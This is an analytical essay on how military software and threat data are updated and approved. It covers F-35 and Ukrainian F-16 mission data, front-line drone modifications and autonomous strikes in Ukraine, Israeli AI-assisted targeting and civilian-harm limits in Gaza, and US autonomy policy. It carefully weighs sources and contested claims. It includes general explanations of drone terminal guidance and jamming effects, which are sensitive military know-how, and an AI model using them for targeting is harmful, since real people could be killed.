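Much of the documented trouble with F-35 mission data concerns tools, equipment and workload. For Block 3F, the software that completed the aircraft's original development, DOT&E expected no validated files before June 2018. It also found the American laboratory using "cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware".

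By 2020 the laboratory had upgraded each of its two test lines from three high-quality signal generators to eight, although the programme office's own study had recommended 16 to 20 in 2014. Many generators are needed because an aircraft near a modern air defence network receives signals from many radars at once. Eight may be enough to show that a file recognises the radar at 9.45 gigahertz, but too few to show that the aircraft can still pick it out among 15 others.

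DOT&E also reported that the programme office had recently reduced or eliminated funding for flight tests of new files, which left testing to laboratories that DOT&E considered inadequate. Reprogramming tools were specific to particular versions of the aircraft's software, and the programme planned to issue a new version every six months. Each new version could therefore create more work for the people who wrote the data, even though the data was nominally separate from the software.

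Workload was also one reason for the partner laboratories. *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs*, a post on a regional blog, reports that the head of the programme announced a compromise in October 2014 that would reduce the load on the American laboratory and give partner nations their own. Japan and Israel would get their files from a laboratory in California. The post is a weak source on the negotiations behind the compromise, but the laboratories it describes at Eglin did open.

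### Ukraine's F-16s

In 2024 the US Air Force had to reprogramme an electronic warfare system with new data for F-16s that were soon due for delivery to Ukraine, although the system was not in the American inventory. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Belgium were planning to give Ukraine about 91 F-16s, according to The War Zone's *Electronic Warfare Systems On Ukraine's F-16s Getting Specially Tuned To Russian Threats*. At least some of the first ones carried pylons with built-in self-protection systems.

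The 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron at Eglin took on the job, Aronson writes in *Dominate the spectrum*. Denmark and Norway supplied data about the system, and the squadron's engineers learned how it worked and how to reprogramme it. They then travelled to a partner country's laboratory, where they developed and tested a mission data file with their allies. The squadron's director said the team had worked out the system in two weeks.

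Those two weeks cover only the learning stage. Aronson does not say how long the whole job took, including writing the file and testing it in the partner's laboratory, so the case does not prove that an alliance can field new threat data in two weeks. The article contains no test results to support the director's claim that the result was a "best-ever mission data file", and he was judging his own squadron's work.

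The Air Force does not generally support electronic warfare systems of foreign origin, and the squadron's chief engineer called the task "uncharted policy." The engineers succeeded by going to the people who had the equipment and understood it, instead of waiting for everything to reach Florida. They could do so because Denmark and Norway knew their own system well enough to explain it. An ally that had bought a system without access to its inner workings would have had much less to offer.

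The squadron also expected to improve later files with Ukrainian combat reports, whereas its foreign customers usually report from training. Ukraine would be the 31st partner nation it supported. Ukraine and Russia both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air defence system, so some signals would need careful interpretation. From a library match, a Ukrainian pilot can learn that an S-300 radar is nearby but not which side is operating it.

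### Threat entries and retrained models

Electronic warfare is a good model for organising changes to autonomous systems. Specialists write the threat data, a headquarters authorises it, the unit decides when to load it, and records show which aircraft have it. The Air Force also rehearses the process in regular exercises. An army could copy all of this for its drones' target libraries if it paid for the laboratories as well as the procedures.

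The technical comparison is weaker for the captain's netted trucks. Engineers can record a radar signal, play it back to the receiver and check whether the new entry matches. If the library works as a simple table, they can also list every known signal that falls inside the entry's ranges, and so find the fishing boats. Signals outside those ranges should get the same response as before. Real equipment is more complicated, as the search times on the F-35 show, but people can usually trace how a change in the table affected the result.

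A retrained recognition model has no separate row for netted trucks. Suppose the old model classified 18,000 of 20,000 test pictures correctly (90%), and the new one classifies 18,400 correctly (92%). The new model may have corrected 600 old mistakes and made 200 new ones on pictures the old model got right. Nobody requested those 200 changes, and the overall score doesn't show them. There may also be other unrequested changes that none of the test pictures would reveal.

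Conventional software can also change in ways nobody requested. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a report on the year to September 2025, describes 17 deficiency reports that test teams wrote about one new version of the aircraft's software. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of too little integration and regression testing. The programme had planned three iterations of that version and needed at least 13. Engineers who retrain a model have even more reason to test functions that used to work, because they have no equivalent code to read and correct, as the F-35's programmers did.

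Mistakes in either kind of system can kill. The F-16 pilot's attack on a Patriot battery in 2003, for example, could have killed someone. But a wrong threat entry often causes only a false warning or wasted jamming, while the captain wants her drones to attack what their model recognises without anyone approving the shot. A retrained drone model should therefore have to pass stricter tests than a threat entry, even though it is harder to test.

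The message that the Air Force sends with each new file could help here. For a retrained model, the specialists could compare the old and new versions picture by picture and tell the captain what had got worse. If most of the 200 new mistakes came from taking milk lorries for fuel tankers, she should keep the old model and accept that it would miss some trucks under netting. If most came from missing tanks in heavy fog, she might reasonably load the new model on a clear night.

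## Drone software changed near the front in Ukraine

American and allied engineers prepared the threat data for Ukraine's F-16s in laboratories, but Ukrainian soldiers rework many of their smaller drones close to the front. The number and variety of these drones make central checks difficult. Ukraine fields about 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The defence ministry counted 105,800 successful drone strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*).

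Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. CSIS writes that a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

### Changes between missions

In a hypothetical example, an FPV unit sends ten drones against supply trucks, and six of them lose their radio link in the last 300 metres because the trucks carry jammers. The unit's technician can retune or replace the radios overnight and test them behind his own lines in the morning. However, friendly jammers that did not affect the old frequency may block the new one, and two units on the same channel can interfere with each other.

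Jammers also disrupt satellite navigation, so the unit could load pictures of the terrain for the drone to compare with the ground below. These pictures are data, and they go out of date when snow falls or shelling flattens a village. If the trucks also have new netting, somebody must retrain the model that recognises them. Retraining takes engineers, labelled pictures and computing power, which a workshop near the front may lack, so the manufacturer or a developer who works with the unit often does it.

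The government sees the need for this tinkering as a problem. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov signs order on new approach to defense procurement of UAVs* (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, complaining in March of a "zoo" of ineffective drones that soldiers had to rework in the trenches. Under his order, battlefield data would determine which drones the state buys. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promises in *Ministry of Defence changes approach to drone procurement* that this will eliminate products that troops are "forced to refine themselves."

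No public account seems to trace a change from a failure at the front to a fielded update, with dates and the name of whoever approved it. West and colleagues argue for organised field modification by citing volunteers who patched drones within days in 2022, but that story has no traceable source. The best-dated recent case is a whole new system, an interceptor that shoots down Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* reports that it went from prototype to successful combat use in less than a year, with support from Brave1, the government's technology programme. That is fast for a weapon, but it gives little idea of how long it takes to field a retrained model or who approves it.

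### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance software completes an attack after an operator has picked the target. For example, the operator marks a truck on a screen while the link to the drone still works. The software stores the truck's appearance, looks for the best match in each new camera image, and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. If the link then fails, the drone continues the attack.

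The unit has to decide how far from the target the software should take over. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree view and takes pictures 640 pixels wide. At 300 metres, the picture covers a width of 600 metres, and a truck six metres long takes up about 6 pixels. At 100 metres, the truck takes up about 19. The software is much less likely to confuse the truck with something else at 100 metres, but in the example the jammers cut the link at 300. If the technician's new radio holds the link down to 100 metres, the operator can lock on later and more reliably. Changing the radio can therefore reduce the number of wrong targets without any change to the recognition software.

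With terminal guidance, a person chooses the specific truck to attack. Software that picks its own target is given only an area and a description, such as "trucks", and attacks whatever matches. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, notes that until recently both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

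A small change to the control logic can blur this difference. If smoke hides the truck for two seconds, the software could abandon the attack, fly on to the truck's last position, or lock on to the nearest similar vehicle. In the last case, the software has picked a different target from the one the operator approved. A workshop might add this behaviour just to waste fewer drones, and people would still call it terminal guidance.

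The operator's choice can also depend heavily on the software. A soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *Знайшов – уразив* was delighted that AI could spot a target a kilometre away and draw a square around it when the operator might not see the target at all. An operator who cannot see what is inside the square can hardly check it before approving the attack.

Published figures do not show how much terminal guidance improves a drone's chances of hitting its target. The defence ministry's monthly totals include hits but not attempts, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate, and there seems to be no public test of the same drones with and without the software. Claims of large gains may well be true where jamming is heavy, because the benefit depends on how often the drone loses its link to the operator.

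Suppose pilots hit the target in 75% of attacks when the link holds. Suppose also that when it fails, unguided drones hit in 5% of attacks and guided drones in 70%.

| Attacks in which the link fails | Hits per 100 without guidance | Hits per 100 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 61 | 74 |
| 60 of 100 | 33 | 72 |

The same software adds 13 hits in the first row and 39 in the second, and a manufacturer could honestly advertise either result. A unit would learn more from its own logs if it recorded every launch, along with the jamming, the distance at which the link failed and the software version.

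### Approval of new systems, and rules on autonomy

Ukraine has made it easier for new weapons to reach the front. Companies can now seek codification, the state's formal approval of a military product, without waiting for the state to confirm an urgent need, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. Ukrinform's *Ukraine eases procurement rules for testing innovative weapons in combat* describes looser rules for testing new products in battle, along with systematic collection of feedback from the soldiers who use them.

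On 12 March 2026 the cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which set up an experimental project for military AI. Asters, another law firm, writes that the project opens up software created by the defence ministry or by military units. The government therefore accepts that units write software and wants others to build on it. UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reports that the cabinet also allowed developers to train AI models for drones on real combat data, through a platform at one of the ministry's centres. The ministry could hold back some of that data from training and use it as a standard test for every retrained model.

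These measures mainly concern how new products reach the front. They leave it unclear whether approval of a drone in March also covers the model its manufacturer sends out in April.

The rules on autonomy are harder to establish. Ukraine's doctrine on unmanned systems dates from 1 January 2024 and covers systems that work autonomously, by remote control or to a pre-set plan. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, cites the doctrine and describes an autonomous system as one that can detect, select and attack targets by itself "within predefined mission parameters". Whoever sets those parameters makes the last human decision before an attack.

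The defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and requires a person to identify and confirm the target, according to people at a press event described in Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. The ban evidently permits terminal guidance, because Fedorov promoted the Shahed interceptor, which recognises and homes in on a target once an operator has selected it and ordered the attack. The ministry may have allowed exceptions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Fedorov, after leaving office, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The press accounts do not make clear whether a captain could run a similar test with her unit.

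### Delta

Delta, Ukraine's battle management software, gives units a shared picture of the battlefield. CSIS traces it to 2016, when volunteers made a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. It grew one application at a time and now combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones, civilians and allied intelligence. Units use it to stream video, tell friend from foe, exchange secure messages and keep their drones out of each other's way.

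Delta is good evidence that people near the front can start a system that a whole army ends up using. The US Army Secretary told senators that Delta connects "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform", although this is probably an exaggeration, given that there are 400 types of drone.

Field changes can weaken those connections. If the technician fits a video transmitter that uses another format, the drone may still fly but its video may no longer reach Delta. A neighbouring unit may then jam the drone because it doesn't recognise it. A headquarters could let units modify their radios freely as long as the modified drone still appears correctly in Delta. That requirement is quick to test and much easier to enforce than a ban.

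### The claim about ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had tested ten drones that found and attacked targets without a person's approval. The source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke at a press event.

According to Glavcom, which gives the fullest account, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes towards an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy anything their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said (quoted in Tyson, 2026, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*).

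Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to the area, which found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Nobody has video of the attack, so the claim that the ten drones killed the soldiers is an inference. It is reasonable if the area was quiet before the test, but artillery and other drones were killing people along the same front. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test. He was therefore relaying other people's account of a product in which he had an interest. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the account.

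The date is also a little odd. Kokhanovskyy said the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack.

Even if the whole account is true, it reveals little about how well the software worked. The inspection apparently found only a handful of targets for ten drones. The other drones may have hit the same targets, crashed or attacked something that nobody found. The only safeguards were the choice of area and the expectation that everyone in it was an enemy soldier. Whoever chose that area made the decision that a commander normally makes for each strike. It is not publicly known who that was or who authorised the test.

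### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, Ukrainian officers and forensic specialists said that people had directed the drone towards the gas station and that its software had then chosen the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank.

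The physical evidence is better than for the Chasiv Yar claim. Investigators recovered Molniya drones that had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run recognition software. The reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The data was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain pictures loaded for navigation and the code that listed which kinds of object to attack. Air defence officials also detected no radio signals from the group of about six drones that carried out the attack.

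The conclusion that the drone in this strike was autonomous still rests partly on inference. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Officials said they had examined its module, but outsiders have seen only similar ones. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but it could have followed terrain pictures to a fixed point instead of choosing a target. The list of objects in the code makes target selection much more likely, but only a record of what the software detected in the last seconds could prove it. Russia has not confirmed the finding.

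The drone also missed. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Three people died because someone sent an experimental drone to attack a gas station in a city and it could not get past a building on the way, not because the recognition software mistook them for a propane tank. A person watching the video might have steered around the building, but would still have been attacking the gas station.

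Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. The paper she co-wrote for CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but also that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true only if end-to-end autonomy also requires a drone to plan its own route and work out how to attack.

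Neither incident is known to have involved a change made by a front-line unit, and Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says that neither weapon was adapting to what it met on the battlefield. The incidents are relevant because the same cheap module that helps an operator stay locked on a target can choose the target if it runs different software.

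### Fast changes, common versions and records

The case for updating drone software quickly is strong. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse Russian drone software. Russian truck crews can do much the same in an afternoon, so a model that Ukraine updates every few months would always lag behind them. Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the Ukrainian developer Winstars.AI, told RBC-Ukraine in *Рік до війни без людей* that onboard software also shortens the time between finding a target and acting on it, and makes a drone less dependent on satellite navigation and a constant communications link.

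If each of the 400 types of drone flies with only three versions of its software, there are 1,200 combinations to support. A pilot who moves to another brigade may find that the same type of drone locks on to a target at a different distance, or behaves differently when it loses the target.

Local testing is also poor at revealing rare mistakes. Suppose one successful strike in 1,000 hits the wrong object. A unit that makes 300 strikes a month would see such a mistake about once every three months, and would probably blame bad luck. At the same rate, the strikes the ministry counted in June would include about 200 such mistakes. If most of these mistakes came from the same software version, only someone who could compare records from many units would notice.

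Those records are easy to lose because an attack drone destroys itself. Small Wars Journal warns that systems without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check whether an attack was lawful. Records from the Russian modules could be recovered only because some drones failed to explode and their data was not encrypted. Ukraine has good reason to encrypt its own data, so it needs to keep the records off the drone. Before each launch, the unit could save the software version, the settings, the search area and the name of whoever approved them. This would take a minute or two and would not slow the technician's work on the radios.

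Ukrainian practitioners mostly answer worries about autonomy by saying that a person stays in control. An association of arms makers told RBC-Ukraine that in most combat systems the algorithm does the calculation and detection, while a commander or operator decides whether to fire. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose unmanned systems unit had no part in the 2024 test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control to avoid civilian casualties. Anthony King, a British researcher quoted by Glavcom, thinks human control is also more effective at the current stage of the war. But Kokhanovskyy says the government is talking to defence companies about loosening the ban.

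These replies address who approves the attack but not the objections about testing and versions. An operator who keeps the final decision may still be using a model that someone retrained badly the night before.

The operator may also give each approval less thought as the number of drones grows. Kokhanovskyy's company is building ALITA, an air defence system with 64 interceptor drones and a crew of two. An operator will still give the final command, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*. If 64 Shaheds arrived together and the two crew members split them, taking five seconds per target, approving every attack would take 160 seconds. A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres per hour covers 8 kilometres in that time. Such quick approval is easier to justify for attacks on Shaheds than for attacks on trucks on a road that civilians also use, because no airliners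 fly over Ukraine during the war.

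## Israeli strike limits in Gaza after 7 October 2023

The Israeli military used software that recommended people and buildings to attack in Gaza, and officers ordered the strikes. Commanders therefore delegated a set of numbers rather than a firing mode. One capped how many civilians an officer could expect to endanger in a strike without asking a superior. Another, according to intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, was the score at which a person counted as a suspected militant.

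### The order of 7 October

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, while attackers were still inside the country, a senior command of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that could each endanger up to 20 civilians. The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024, and Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises the newspaper's findings. The order covered thousands of locations and low-ranking militants. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF had previously attacked these militants only when they were alone outside.

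| When | Civilians a strike could be expected to endanger |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars with Hamas | Zero for most strikes, up to 5 for some, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Up to 20, on a mid-ranking officer's approval |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | A further limit of 500 a day across all strikes |
| Two days later | No daily limit |
| November 2023 | Half the earlier number for low-priority targets |

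A senior officer told the Times that Israel believed its existence was at stake. It feared an invasion from Lebanon by Hezbollah, another armed group, and wanted thousands of strikes in a short time. Senior commanders, who normally approved strikes, could not examine that many. This is a serious argument for delegation, but it does not explain how many civilians mid-ranking officers were allowed to endanger. The IDF could have let them approve strikes expected to endanger nobody, or up to five people, and left the rest to their superiors. Common Dreams reports that mid-ranking officers still needed senior approval for some strikes, such as those near schools and health sites. Senior officers also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians.

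The daily limit mattered because the supply of targets was growing. Israel used up its pre-war list within days and turned to software, including the Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said such a system had produced 100 targets in a day during the May 2021 fighting, up from 50 per year. On the 35th day of the 2023 war, the IDF announced that it had hit 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. That figure comes from *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile summary by Turkey's state broadcaster, TRT Haber, of an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972.

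If each target took a separate strike, a daily limit of 500 endangered civilians would have allowed an average of little more than one per strike. At 20 civilians each, 25 strikes would have reached the limit. After the limit ended, the total number of civilians that officers could put at risk grew with every new target. IDF sources told the Times that the daily limit was a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought officers might have read it as a quota.

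The Times reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped choose or approve targets. Many of its sources are unnamed, but the IDF confirmed that its rules had changed after 7 October, and said its methods had consistently followed the law. Even after November, the rules remained far looser than before the war, according to a wire report in Country News.

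### Lavender's scores

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, described a second system. Its main evidence is the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war.

The officers said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target, and the list peaked at 37,000 people. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, suggests features for a system of this kind, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses, which civilians who flee their homes also do.

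About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from the list and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, a figure nobody independent has audited. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the sample contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate probably lay between 7% and 14%. On a list of 37,000, that would be roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people wrongly listed.

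The result also depended on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained Lavender partly on data about civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted the identification of a civil defence worker as correct.

The threshold also changed. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. The list then sometimes filled with police officers and civil defence staff. The 90% result from the sample is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower threshold, because lowering the threshold usually raises the share of mistakes, as it did for the captain's drones.

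It is not publicly known who had the authority to lower the threshold. Another officer told Abraham that he had decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets entered their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to check that the voice on the phone was a man's, since the groups' armed wings have no women. The check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but miss one he had given to his son or brother, which B. described as the most common kind of mistake.

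The civilian harm the army permitted depended on the target's rank. Two sources put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and sources said the army accepted more than 100 on several occasions for a battalion or brigade commander. For Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, one source put the number at about 300.

These accounts partly conflict. B. remembered the limit for junior militants falling from 15 to five after the first week and then rising again, while the Times dates the reduction to November. The Times had documents as well as interviews, so its dates are probably more reliable, though operations rooms may have used different limits. Another officer, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, it was ending just as the army approved automatic use of Lavender's list. But another source said that the home-tracking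 systems did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks into the war. The testimony cannot support a confident estimate of how many strikes began with a Lavender score.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejected most of this in a statement to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

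The IDF said that its procedures require it to assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage separately for each target, rather than by category, and that it does not attack when the expected harm would be excessive. It defended unguided bombs as standard equipment in developed militaries, said that its trained pilots release them at a point the aircraft calculates, and added that most of the munitions it used were guided. It "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields by placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools.

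In June 2024 the IDF said that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes" and that an authorised officer must approve each target. It later told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage".

The IDF's denial that it uses any predictive system is the hardest part of its account to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre. He described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had a scoring tool by 2021, but not of how officers used Lavender after October 2023. Ynet's summary of the Times investigation describes Lavender as a database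 of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the IDF's version.

The only sources for the claim of 20-second reviews are unnamed officers. The claim is compatible with much of the IDF's reply, because a busy operations room can skip an independent check that a directive requires. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully test the competing claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

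### Estimating who was in the building

A limit of 20 restrains an officer only if someone can estimate how many civilians are present. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains that the IDF made this estimate by dividing Gaza into 620 sectors, each several city blocks in size, and comparing phone use in each sector with its pre-war level. If half the phones had gone, officers assumed that half the residents of every building in the sector had gone too.

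Suppose that 30 civilians lived in a building before the war, and half the phones in its sector have gone silent. The estimate is then 15 civilians, so a mid-ranking officer may approve the strike. If nobody has left and a displaced family of eight has moved in, the strike endangers 38. A power cut can also make the estimate too low, since it silences phones without moving anyone.

Tracking targets to their homes probably made the estimate less accurate, because the method assumed that each target's building was as full as the neighbourhood's average. A man's return home at night suggests that his household has stayed, so his building is likely to be fuller than the average for a half-empty neighbourhood.

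The Just Security article does not object to statistical estimates in themselves. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers to estimate German tank production at 246 a month, while intelligence reports put it at 1,400. Captured records later showed that the figure was 245. But the IDF rarely counted the civilians its strikes had killed, so it could not check whether an estimate of 15 was correct or the real number was 38. The article concludes that using the method in this way broke the duty to take feasible precautions, because drones could have watched most buildings before a strike. It says the IDF is likely to answer that better intelligence was not feasible in the first days, and accepts that this may be true of some strikes.

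According to TRT Haber's summary, the IDF had reviewed only about 150 cases by August 2026, and no senior officer had stood trial. The summary also alleges that when the military killed someone an algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, the records would show almost no misidentifications, however many there were.

### Three changes at once

The threshold, the review and the civilian limit act on the same strikes, so their effects multiply. In a hypothetical example, a strict threshold marks 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and a careful review removes 80 of those 100. With a limit of five civilians, officers can attack 30% of the remaining people, and each strike kills two bystanders on average.

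Now suppose that a lower threshold marks 2,000 people as targets, 400 of them wrongly, and that a hurried review removes only 10% of the mistakes. A limit of 20 bystander deaths per strike lets officers attack 90% of the people still marked, and each strike kills six bystanders on average.

| Change | Strikes | Strikes on people who are not militants | Bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 276 | 6 | 552 |
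| Lower threshold only | 504 | 24 | 1,008 |
| Shorter review only | 297 | 27 | 594 |
| Higher civilian limit only | 828 | 18 | 4,968 |
| All three | 1,764 | 324 | 10,584 |

Each change alone multiplies the number of strikes on the wrong people by between 3 and 4.5, and all three together multiply it by 54. A data scientist could defend the new threshold, operations room staff the shorter review and a general the higher limit, without any of them having seen the combined figure in the bottom row. Whoever approves one of these numbers needs to know the current values of the other two.

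The limit should also become stricter as the evidence gets weaker. If there is a 40% chance that the target is not a militant, there is the same chance that the strike will kill a household for no military gain. According to Abraham's sources, the limit for junior targets was the same regardless of their importance, and nothing in their accounts suggests that it fell when officers lowered the threshold.

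### A fixed number and the law

Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the rule, but Lawfare notes that both accept it as customary law. A limit of 20 expected civilian deaths caps the harm without accounting for the military advantage. Fifteen expected civilian deaths might be lawful if the strike would stop a rocket crew about to fire on a town, but clearly excessive if it would kill one sleeping guard.

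The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, which defends the IDF against the Times, also argues that a casualty threshold determines who may decide on a strike and does not authorise that number of deaths. Decisions above the threshold go to a more senior commander with more experience and more help, but an officer deciding below it must still judge proportionality and take feasible precautions. Geoffrey Corn, who co-wrote the piece, was formerly the U.S. Army's senior adviser on the law of war, according to CERL, an American centre for ethics and law. He and his co-author had visited Israel and received briefings from the IDF. They complain that the Times described strikes that went ahead but not those that commanders had cancelled, and they consider wider delegation normal in a campaign involving up to five divisions.

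They are right that 20 was not a quota for every strike. Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, counted some 15,000 deaths in roughly the first six weeks, and the IDF hit about 15,000 targets in the first five, or around one death per target. But that average includes empty buildings and hides some very deadly attacks. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* refers to 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The average also cannot settle whether the strikes were lawful. Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains that the law judges each attack on the information reasonably available when the commander decided.

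A numerical limit can restrain officers who would otherwise have none. It is quick to apply, easy to audit, and does not depend on the mood of an officer who has just lost friends. B. testified that when the limit fell to five, attacks became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family inside. His testimony also shows that the restraint depends on how high the limit is. Few family homes hold more than 20 civilians, so after the order of 7 October, senior officers no longer decided most of the strikes where their decision had mattered.

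A generous limit may also replace the judgment that is supposed to follow it. Checking that 14 expected deaths fall below a limit of 20 is much easier than judging whether 14 deaths are excessive, especially with dozens of targets to clear in a day. One officer told Abraham that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist", which the IDF denies. The IDF's records could help settle this if they show how often officers refused strikes within the limit because the harm would be excessive. Frequent refusals would mean the legal test was working, while almost none would mean the limit had replaced it.

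Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. How far either argument holds depends on how officers used the recommendations, and the IDF and its former staff disagree about that.

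### American approval levels

The United States has also limited the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike, but with lower numbers. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, described a "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths that planners would accept for a given target. Abraham quotes him as saying that the value was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, a four-star general, for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. In Gaza after 7 October, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike expected to kill that many.

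The war against Islamic State differed from the war in Gaza because Islamic State had not recently invaded the United States, and local forces did most of the ground fighting against it. Referring decisions to senior commanders also works only if few strikes need it. A general who spent ten minutes on each of 430 strikes would need about 72 hours to review one day's list. He would have to refuse most of them unread, appoint deputies, or spend as little time on each one as B. did.

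## United States rules on changes to autonomous weapons

Limits like General Gersten's control how many civilians a commander may endanger in a strike. The United States regulates the autonomy of its weapons separately, mainly through Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon-wide policy. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012 and covers how the armed services design, test, field and use these weapons, and what they must do after someone changes one. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but none appears to have become public by early December.

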